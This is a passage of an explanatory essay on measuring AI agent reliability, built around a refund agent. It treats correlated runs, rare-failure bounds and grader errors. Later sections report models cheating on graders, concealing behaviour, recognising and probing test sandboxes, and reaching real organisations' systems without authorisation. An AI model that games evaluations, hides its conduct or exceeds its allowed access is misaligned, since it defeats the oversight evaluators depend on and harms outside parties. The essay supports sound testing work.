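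Runs of the same scenario share details such as the wording of the note, the amount and the order. An agent that recognises a clumsy forgery once will probably recognise it the next four times. Suppose the agent always falls for one style of note, and that style makes up 5% of the forgeries the shop will receive. There is a 36% chance that twenty randomly chosen notes include none in that style, however often the tester repeats them. With a hundred different notes, run once each, the chance falls to 0.6%.

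Most agents fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a formula for similar cases, such as interviews with several members of one household. If *N* is the total number of runs, *k* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, then the effective number of independent runs is roughly

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective runs out of 100 | Upper limit after a clean test |
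|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.4% |
| 0.7 | 26 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

A tester can't learn ρ from a clean test, because every run has the same outcome, so they need data from a test with some failures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest such data set in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, for a total of 60,000 runs.

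One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same 63.5% chance of success, the agent would solve 10% of the tasks in all of five attempts and 99% at least once. It actually solved 49.1% in all five and 76.2% at least once, so it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Under a standard statistical model of how tasks differ, these two results correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between attempts at the same task.

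Refund scenarios may be less strongly correlated than coding tasks, and results from one agent are weak evidence for a general rule. But if the correlation were 0.7, the 100 clean runs would be equivalent to 26 independent runs, and the tester should report a limit of about 11% instead of 3%.

With a fixed budget, adding scenarios is therefore usually better than adding repetitions. Repetition is useful for measuring how often the agent fails in one particular dangerous situation. If the shop has already seen one forgery succeed, it may want to run exactly that forgery 300 times.

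### How much identical runs differ

Many published scores come from a single run of each task. To measure how much such scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each set-up unchanged. The best and worst scores for each set-up differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be luck.

The spread was just as large, and sometimes larger, with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the random draw. This is because the software that runs the models also introduces small differences, for example in how it rounds numbers and groups requests from several users. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

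A fairly stable total score can hide large swings on individual tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, one model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across three attempts at the same task from an identical starting state. On an expense-reimbursement task, one model's score dropped from 0.80 in one run to 0.10 in another. A different model performed consistently but poorly, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

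A stable total is also weak evidence about tasks outside the benchmark. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports five runs on each of 50 software problems. The new agent averaged 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, and the two comparison agents had standard deviations of 2.2 and 3.4. Drawing a new set of 50 problems for each run would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance alone. The reported figure is smaller because the agent faced the same 50 problems in every run, so it shouldn't be used as the margin of error for other problems.

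Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly for 15 models. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. Their score for each task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only whether the agent does the same thing each time.

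Average consistency was low for all the models. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can attempt a task in more ways, which makes its runs more varied.

One of the two benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service, which is close to the refund agent's job. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The most recent models broke the rules much less often, but five runs per task are far too few to measure a failure that happens once in a thousand.

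*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) is the most intensive study of a single task. The researchers had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw.

The accuracy of identical runs of one pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average accuracies of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A comparison based on three runs of each pairing therefore ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Distinguishing the pairings reliably would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

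When the difference halves, the tester needs about four times as many runs, and this also applies to rare failures. If the shop rewrites its prompt hoping to cut unapproved refunds from 2% of runs to 1%, it needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. At that rate, a team that ran the agent five times would have an 85% chance of getting no violations. If one of the runs did break the rules, the team might well choose it as the best.

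### Success in every one of many runs

A shop cares more about a whole day of conversations than about a single one. If each conversation succeeds independently with probability *q*, all *k* conversations succeed with probability *q*ᵏ.

| Success per run | All of 10 runs | All of 100 runs | All of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

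An agent with a 99% success rate will probably fail at least once in 100 conversations. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a failure, its failure rate can be at most about 1 in 1,950. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 5,841 test runs with no failures.

The SIL 3 row of the earlier table also offers limited reassurance. After 2,995 clean runs, a shop can claim a failure probability below 0.001 per chat. At 200 chats a day, that still allows an average of up to one unapproved refund every five days.

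Benchmarks report this kind of success as pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. The more common pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds. Suppose the refund agent handles a forged note correctly in nine of ten runs. If the tester picks five of those runs at random, there is a 50% chance that all five are correct, so pass^5 is 0.5. At least one of the five is always correct, so pass@5 is 1. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may reasonably care about pass@k. The shop should look at pass^k, because it can't reverse a refund on the grounds that the agent would have refused it on another try.

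Neither measure accounts for how bad a failure is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. In a run count, an unapproved refund of £101 and one of £5,000 each count as one failure. The shop could make a separate claim about refunds above £1,000, but failures of that size are probably rarer, so it would need more runs to show that they are rare enough.

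### When failures must be extremely rare

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody can test them for long enough to confirm it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the computer would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so a laboratory testing one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still wait 114 years.

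Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by repairing each bug and projecting the improvement forward. In data from one real program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Results for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

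Littlewood and Strigini published a related argument in the same year. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the central result: if a system has run for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about 50%. A simple way to derive this is to assume that every failure rate was equally plausible before the test. The probability of *t* more failure-free hours is then

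n / (n + t)

For *t* = *n* this is one half, and for *t* = 10*n* it is 1/11, or about 9%. A system that must run for a billion hours without an accident would therefore need a test of around a billion hours just to have even odds of doing so.

The US research organisation RAND popularised a similar calculation for automated cars. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, American roads see a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no more than 10 per billion miles, makers would need 300 million miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 30 miles per hour would take 11 years to cover that distance. If the target were lowered to one fatal accident per billion miles because the public expects machines to be safer than people, the same fleet would need 114 years.

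The service record of an existing product doesn't easily fill the gap. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) says that a "proven in use" claim at SIL 4 needs 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years of operation, and that this many hours are hard to collect in practice. For SIL 1 the paper asks for 3 million hours, which fits the lower edge of the SIL 1 band. Ladkin and Littlewood's figure is a tenth of that and fits the upper edge.

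*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that only relatively modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified. Such claims can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case. Because it probably isn't possible in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

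The refund agent is a more favourable case than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in service but run quickly in tests. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test could reach the aviation target after 16 days of testing. They warned that such systems usually take longer to run each test, and that someone has to check every answer.

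If a simulated chat takes two minutes, the 29,956 runs for the SIL 4 edge would take 42 days one after another, or ten hours with 100 running at a time. The cost depends heavily on the set-up. In the flight-delay experiment, the same job on the same model cost an estimated $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another. At those prices, the full test would cost about $2,400 or $55,700.

So a well-funded tester could afford the runs. It is much harder to find 30,000 scenarios that truly differ from one another and resemble what customers will do, and the tester has to start the count again whenever the shop changes the agent.

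### How much can earlier evidence reduce the testing?

The 50% rule applies only when nothing else is known about the system, and engineers who have read the design and checked the code know more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore combine testing with a prior probability, which is how likely the engineers thought it was, before the test, that the system had no faults. This argument is Bayesian because it updates an earlier belief with new evidence.

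Suppose engineers have examined the refund guard and are 95% sure that it has no fault. The guard then handles *n* test requests correctly. A conservative calculation assumes that any fault has whatever failure rate would make the prediction worst. The chance that the guard handles the next 10*n* requests correctly is then at least 96%, compared with 9% when only the test results were known. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same tenfold gain as a rule of thumb.

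Bloomfield and Rushby add a second step, called bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. Engineers might need confidence for only 100,000 hours at first, which takes 10,000 hours of testing, given the tenfold gain. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are in service. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early passengers take a larger risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but consider the method sound as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and the prior confidence is justified.

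Most of the result comes from that prior confidence. In the guard example, the chance of success was at least 95% before testing, and testing raised this minimum by only about one percentage point. If the engineers were justified in being only 50% sure that the guard had no fault, the minimum after the same test would be 60%. A test can't correct an overconfident prior unless it is long enough to reveal the fault.

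The argument is also much better suited to the guard, whose code an engineer can read, than to the language model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand machine learning this well, because its inner workings develop through training and are opaque to detailed inspection. A model that chooses its words by a random draw is also unlikely to have a failure probability of exactly zero. The tester could still use a weaker prior, such as an 80% belief that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. But the evidence for this would mostly come from earlier tests of similar agents, and the tester would have to explain why they were similar enough.

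### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the tester notices every failure and never reports one that didn't happen. Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect failure detection among their conditions. People can't read every transcript from thousands of runs, so a program or another language model usually grades them.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. An audit of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench found errors in 24, including incorrect answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents were clearly more accurate on these than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve.

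A language model that acts as judge introduces further errors. Naik and colleagues reviewed research on such judges and report that the judges' verdicts on whether code was correct agreed only weakly with the results of running it. Judges that compared two answers often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Rabanser and colleagues relied on a language model to detect safety violations and list this as a limitation of their work.

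Missed failures and false alarms affect a clean test differently. If the grader detects a share *s* of the real failures, the tester has to divide the upper limit by *s*:

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

The simple judge in the tests by Sun and colleagues missed 15% to 28% of failures. If a judge with that miss rate found no failures in 299 runs, the runs would support a limit of 1.2% to 1.4% instead of 1%. This correction is small, but it assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If the judge never flags split payments as violations, no number of runs will reveal them.

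False alarms do more damage when failures are rare. Suppose the grader wrongly reports a violation in 1% of clean runs. A perfect agent would then complete 299 runs without a reported violation only 5% of the time. The tester can solve this by having a person check every reported violation, because there will be only a few. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with the rule violations their software flagged, and cleared seven files after reading them.

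Checking the violations a grader reports doesn't reveal the ones it missed, so the tester can also plant known violations among the transcripts and count how many the grader finds. If it finds all 59 of 59, its detection rate is probably above 95%, by the same formula as for clean runs. The planted violations have to resemble real ones, or the estimated detection rate will be too high.

An agent may also exploit the grader. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which a model cheated in 7 of 164 attempts. If METR had counted those attempts as successes, the model would have scored far above human experts.

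The refund limit is easier to grade than most claims because a short program can compare the payment ledger with the approval log. But if the operator also claims that the agent never promises a customer more than £100, someone or something has to interpret the conversation. Two careful people could disagree about whether "I'm sure we can sort out the full amount for you" is a promise.

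## What do passes on a limited set of scenarios say about the situations not tested?

A tester who gets 299 clean runs can claim a failure probability below 1%, but only for the mix of situations those runs came from. Customers may bring a different mix, and some will bring situations that nobody thought to test.

### One agent, three failure rates

Suppose the refund agent never breaks its limit in routine chats but breaks it in 10% of disputed ones, where the customer contests the shop's first answer. Its overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of chat occurs:

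p = (share routine × 0%) + (share disputed × 10%)

| Who chooses the chats | Share disputed | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tester who wants equal numbers of both kinds | 50% | 5% |
| Ordinary customers | 2% | 0.2% |
| An attacker who always starts a dispute | 100% | 10% |

All three rates are correct for the same agent. Reliability engineers call the mix of situations a system encounters in use its operational profile, and a failure rate means little unless that profile is specified.

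The shop can still predict its field rate from the half-and-half test if the tester reported the failure rates for the two kinds of chat separately. The 5% total is not enough, because an agent that fails in 5% of routine chats and 5% of disputed ones would get the same total but fail 25 times as often with ordinary customers.

The tester also needs good evidence about the common cases. If the test included 300 routine chats and found no failures in them, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is 1%. Because routine chats make up 98% of the field mix, they could add almost one percentage point to the field rate, about five times what the disputes contribute. A test that concentrates on hard cases can therefore leave the field rate very uncertain.

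A change in the mix of chats can change the failure rate even if the agent stays the same. If a batch of faulty kettles raises the share of disputed chats from 2% to 6%, the failure rate triples from 0.2% to 0.6%.

### Drawing the tests from real traffic

The most direct way to get the mix of scenarios right is to copy it from real use, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and repeated the count on real traffic after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

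They compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where both methods applied, the real mix of prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often customers will run into those weaknesses.

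The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it occurred in 35.2.

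Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the real ChatGPT, and little came from the mix of conversations. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tests of the refund agent could have a larger error from this source, because its dummy payment system is much harder to make realistic than a chat window. The main results also exclude OpenAI's coding agent and business customers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that use tools.

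Real traffic contains few of the dangerous cases that a simulation can stage. If one chat in 10,000 contains a forged approval, a sample of 10,000 real chats has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Carmakers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but its design can't handle the situation. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings, doesn't cover this case because nothing has broken.

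The carmaker specifies an operating domain, such as motorways in dry weather, and sorts the relevant scenarios into four areas. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains these areas and the goals for each. The refund examples here are invented.

| Area | Refund example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | A customer wants £20 for a chipped mug | Confirm that it works |
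| 2. Known, hazardous | Two broken items on one order, £60 each | Evaluate the risk and change the design until it is acceptable |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | Until last week, a refund request inside a photograph | Search for such cases and show statistically that the remaining risk is low |
| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | An unusual request that the agent happens to handle well | Nothing specific |

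The size of an area is the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that occurs every day can do more damage than a thousand that never occur. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard offers no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk instead.

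In one of the standard's examples, the numerical target is that an emergency braking system should brake without reason no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the calculation. The carmaker divides the total distance that people drive by the number of such collisions, then works out how far test cars must drive without braking without reason to show that the system is no worse.

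The shop could likewise compare the agent with its clerks. If the clerks overpay once in 5,000 refunds, the agent would need about 15,000 chats without an overpayment to show with 95% confidence that it overpays no more often than they do. At 200 chats a day, that takes 75 days. For highly automated cars, the required test distances become impractical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten this driving and found none that could fully replace it.

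ISO 21448 also requires carmakers to consider whether dangerous conditions tend to occur together. Suppose 2% of chats involve a dispute and 10% concern orders above £100. Customers probably argue more about expensive items. If half of the disputes concern such orders, 1% of all chats involve both, five times the 0.2% a tester would get by assuming the two are unrelated and multiplying the percentages.

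### What carries over from cars to agents

The operating domain, the four areas and the comparison with people all apply to the refund agent with little change. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty would exist without AI, because developers can't foresee every situation in an open environment, whatever technology they use. Their remedies would also suit a shop, which could write down the assumptions behind the design, watch for signs during use that those assumptions are wrong, and be prepared to withdraw the system.

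The way carmakers describe scenarios is much harder to transfer to chats. Reichenbächer and colleagues break each vehicle's movement into actions, such as changing lane or slowing down, and fit a curve to each. A tester can then vary the gap between two cars in small steps and find the point at which problems begin. Chats have no comparable scale. "Please refund the full £140" and "The manager agreed to refund the full £140" differ by a few words, but the agent might refuse the first and pay the second.

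A car can also do only a few things, such as steer, brake and accelerate, whereas an agent with tools for refunds, store credit and email can combine them in sequences that nobody has listed. Each new tool adds more possible sequences.

Attackers make the biggest difference. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a carmaker can reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It excludes deliberate abuse and cybersecurity threats, and refers to a separate standard for attacks. For the refund agent, people who want money will search for unknown hazardous scenarios. When one finds a forgery that works, others may copy it, and a scenario that occurred in one chat in 10,000 last month may occur in one in 100 this month.

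The shop therefore needs separate claims for customers and attackers. For ordinary customers, it can claim a failure rate under a stated mix of scenarios. The relevant figure for attackers is the agent's failure rate in its worst scenario, because it is safer to assume they will use whichever scenario works best.

### Counting the failure types seen only once

The tester can use the failures in a test to estimate how many chats will bring a new kind of failure. Suppose the tester draws 500 chats at random from real traffic, runs each once and sorts the failures into types. Some types appear several times, and five appear only once. The chance that the next chat will bring a type not yet seen is then about

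s / n = 5 / 500 = 1%

where *s* is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of runs, including the clean ones.

This is because exactly five of the 500 runs showed a type of failure that is missing from the other 499. The next chat is in much the same position as one run compared with the other 499, so its chance of showing a new type of failure is about 5 in 500.

The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, a kind of software testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. In one example, 63.6 million inputs had triggered 447 paths through a program exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would trigger a new path was about 7 in a million.

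However, a fuzzer's inputs don't resemble what people do. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the estimate to reports from people trying out software before its release. They argue that a developer should care more about this probability than about the number of remaining defects, because ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

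The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples after 25 reports and 57% after 50. The shop shouldn't treat its 1% as an upper limit, since chance alone could easily have made the estimate half or twice as large.

The estimate also depends on how the tester ran the test:

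- The chats must come from the mix the agent will meet, and the agent must stay the same throughout. Attackers who look for new failures don't draw from that mix.
- Each chat should be a separate draw. If the tester runs 100 scenarios five times each, a failure that belongs to one scenario tends to appear several times or not at all. Few types then appear only once, and the estimate is too low.
- The tester has to decide what counts as a type. If five different forgeries all go under "forged documents", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero.

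A test with no failures also gives an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. The upper limit from the previous section is a better figure, and after 500 runs without a failure it is 0.6%.

Like a count of failed runs, the estimate also ignores how serious a failure is.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast failures that haven't occurred in the test. A forged note that fails once might still succeed on the 200th attempt, because the model's replies vary. So they estimated the probability that the model would misbehave on each input. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of inputs rises.

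If *Q* is the probability of misbehaviour for the riskiest of *n* inputs, the pattern is roughly

−ln Q = C / nᵃ

where the tester fits *C* and *a* to the ten riskiest inputs in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 forged notes succeeds in 0.1% of attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds in 3.2%. The values of −ln *Q* are 6.9 and 3.45, so each tenfold increase in notes halves the value. For 10,000 notes it would be 1.73, which means that the riskiest note would succeed in about 18% of attempts. For 100,000 notes, the forecast is 42%.

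The researchers tested this method mainly on requests to Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

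A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as a success if the true probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts. For an agent, each attempt is an entire run with tool calls, so estimating these probabilities would take much more compute.

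The method assumes that test inputs and service inputs come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the sources differ. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), forecasts are too low if service includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. If all 1,000 forged notes were typed messages and attackers start sending doctored photographs of approvals, the 42% might be far too low.

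*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers by also using a deliberately unsafe version of the model. In many cases, answers that looked rare enough to ignore would still have occurred at the scale of a real deployment. But building the unsafe version requires access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have.

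### Testing outside the expected mix

A tester can also search for failures deliberately, using inputs that customers are unlikely to send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search can find extreme failures without showing how probable they are. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones because the tester looked in the wrong place.

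Lohn argues for testing outside the expected distribution. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection as its training data, but real use brings inputs from elsewhere. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell only gradually as the inputs became less familiar, although people often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain bounds and fails abruptly beyond them.

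If that also holds for the refund agent, the shop can measure its safety margin. The tester might start with fluent English, then add spelling mistakes, then mix in Polish, and finally use only Polish. If the failure rate rises from 0% to 1% to 3%, a few unusual chats will do little harm once the agent is in use. If it jumps to 40% at the first spelling mistake, the agent is unsafe even for ordinary customers who type badly.

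Lohn's results date from 2020 and come from much simpler systems than today's agents. A gradual decline on average can also hide isolated failures, because a slight change in the input can significantly change a model's output, as Nolte and colleagues explain. The Polish test is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular phrase could unlock payments.

Another option is to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Lohn considers this useful where someone can take over, but it doesn't show how the model will behave if nobody does. A shop with employees at their desks can use this option more easily than the maker of a driverless car. But a good forgery looks like an ordinary approval, so the detector would probably let it through.

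The shop should keep these results out of its average failure rate. If the claim covers only English chats, failures in Polish don't contradict it, but they show that the shop needs a way to stop the agent from handling Polish chats, since customers won't know the claim is limited to English.

### How closely must the test match the use?

Richard and colleagues discuss these problems together in their work on military command systems. A test covers a particular system, under particular conditions, at a limited number of points, using particular measures. Its results support a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these four matches actual use. Richard and colleagues identify ways in which agents weaken the usual assumptions behind such a match, and most of these also apply to the refund agent.

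| What has to match | What the tester assumes | How the refund agent can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The shop will use the agent that the tester examined | It remembers earlier chats, or gains a tool after the test |
| The conditions | The tester has chosen the inputs | The agent decides which help pages and orders to look up |
| The sampled points | One £140 request can stand for similar ones | Similar requests lead to different sequences of steps |
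| The measures | The final payment shows whether the run went well | The payment is correct, but the agent read another customer's order on the way |

A military example shows how sampling can go wrong. A planning agent proposes to transfer two units. One does maintenance, and the other protects the main force, which is due to attack in an hour. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "transfer a unit" and might test only the transfer of the maintenance unit, which is harmless.

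Failures are also harder to explain when the agent chooses its own sources. Suppose the tester raises the refund in a scenario from £40 to £140 and the agent looks up a different help page. If the agent then overpays, either the amount or the page could be the cause. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, a mismatch in conditions that the next section examines.

The argument shows where a test may fail to match the use, but it doesn't measure how much each mismatch matters. In the OpenAI forecasts, differences in the test environment caused a 21-fold error for calculator hacking, while differences in the mix of conversations caused much smaller errors. Other systems could easily show the opposite pattern, so a shop would have to make its own comparison, for example by replaying past chats in the simulation and checking whether the agent fails as often as it did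 in the original chats.

The match is much easier to establish for the guard than for the agent because the guard receives only an order number, an amount and an approval record, not the chat. A tester can cover the important combinations: £99.99, £100 and £100.01; one payment or several; and an approval that is valid, missing or meant for another order.

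## Does an agent behave in use as it did under test?

A tester could copy the shop's mix of chats exactly and still get the wrong failure rate, because the refund agent may act differently when it recognises a test. The replica of the shop may also not work as its builders intended. Only a comparison with real use can show how much either problem matters. Williams and colleagues made such a comparison for ChatGPT, but their results are only indirect evidence about agents that use tools.

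### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In a replica of the shop, the clues might be that every customer joined on the same day or that forged notes turn up suspiciously often. An agent with tools can also search for clues. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

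Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In 2026, Apollo measured rates of 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast.

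The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret because the model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and written about fewer of them. METR (2026) also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how prone models are to distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. For the refund agent, a tester could measure the ability by asking the model to sort 100 real chats and 100 simulated ones. If it sorts 90% of them correctly, the simulated chats contain clues, but the model may never think about those clues while handling a refund. To check whether it does, the tester has to read its reasoning in ordinary runs. Outsiders can't always do this. Souly and colleagues had the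 full reasoning of the three Claude models they tested, but not of GPT-5.

None of these measurements shows whether awareness changes what a model does. To find out, the tester has to change the clues that suggest a test and keep everything else the same. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because a crude forgery is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. Apollo and OpenAI found causal evidence that awareness made models less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information.

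### Better or worse than in real use

If an agent recognises a share *a* of the test runs as tests, its failure rate in the test is

p(test) = a × p(aware) + (1 − a) × p(unaware)

If the agent never mistakes a real customer for a tester, its failure rate in use is p(unaware). The table shows two invented refund agents that each recognise 40% of test runs as tests.

| Behaviour when the agent recognises a test | Failure rate when aware | Failure rate when unaware | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
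|---|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the rules more carefully | 1% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| It assumes that the money isn't real and pays | 6% | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The test makes one agent look safer than it is and the other look more dangerous. A tester who knows only that an agent often recognises tests can't tell whether the result understates or overstates the danger.

If a test produces no failures, a cautious tester could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. If the model does so in 16% of 300 runs, 252 remain, and the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. If it does so in 43%, 171 remain and the limit is 1.7%. These corrections are small, but they don't account for runs in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

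METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so visible, because OpenAI noticed and reported them and would probably have noticed worse behaviour too. A future model with far fewer visible problems could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

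A developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Such tasks probably contain fewer clues that they are tests than invented ones do, though a model might still detect that the surrounding files or tools are artificial.

### "Simulated" is also a claim

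Anyone who calls a test simulated is claiming that the agent's actions had no real effects, and that claim can be false. Suppose the shop builds the replica by copying its whole system and connects the refund tool to a dummy payment system, but forgets to do the same for the email tool. Real customers will then receive the emails the agent sends during the test.

Several AI companies discovered errors of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of one of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the internet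 available.

OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case in one of Irregular's tests, where an invented target happened to share its name with a real website and the model attacked the real one. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real organisations.

Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500, but this isn't a useful failure rate because many of the other runs may never have brought the model into contact with a real system. Runs without that contact give little evidence of what the model would have done with it.

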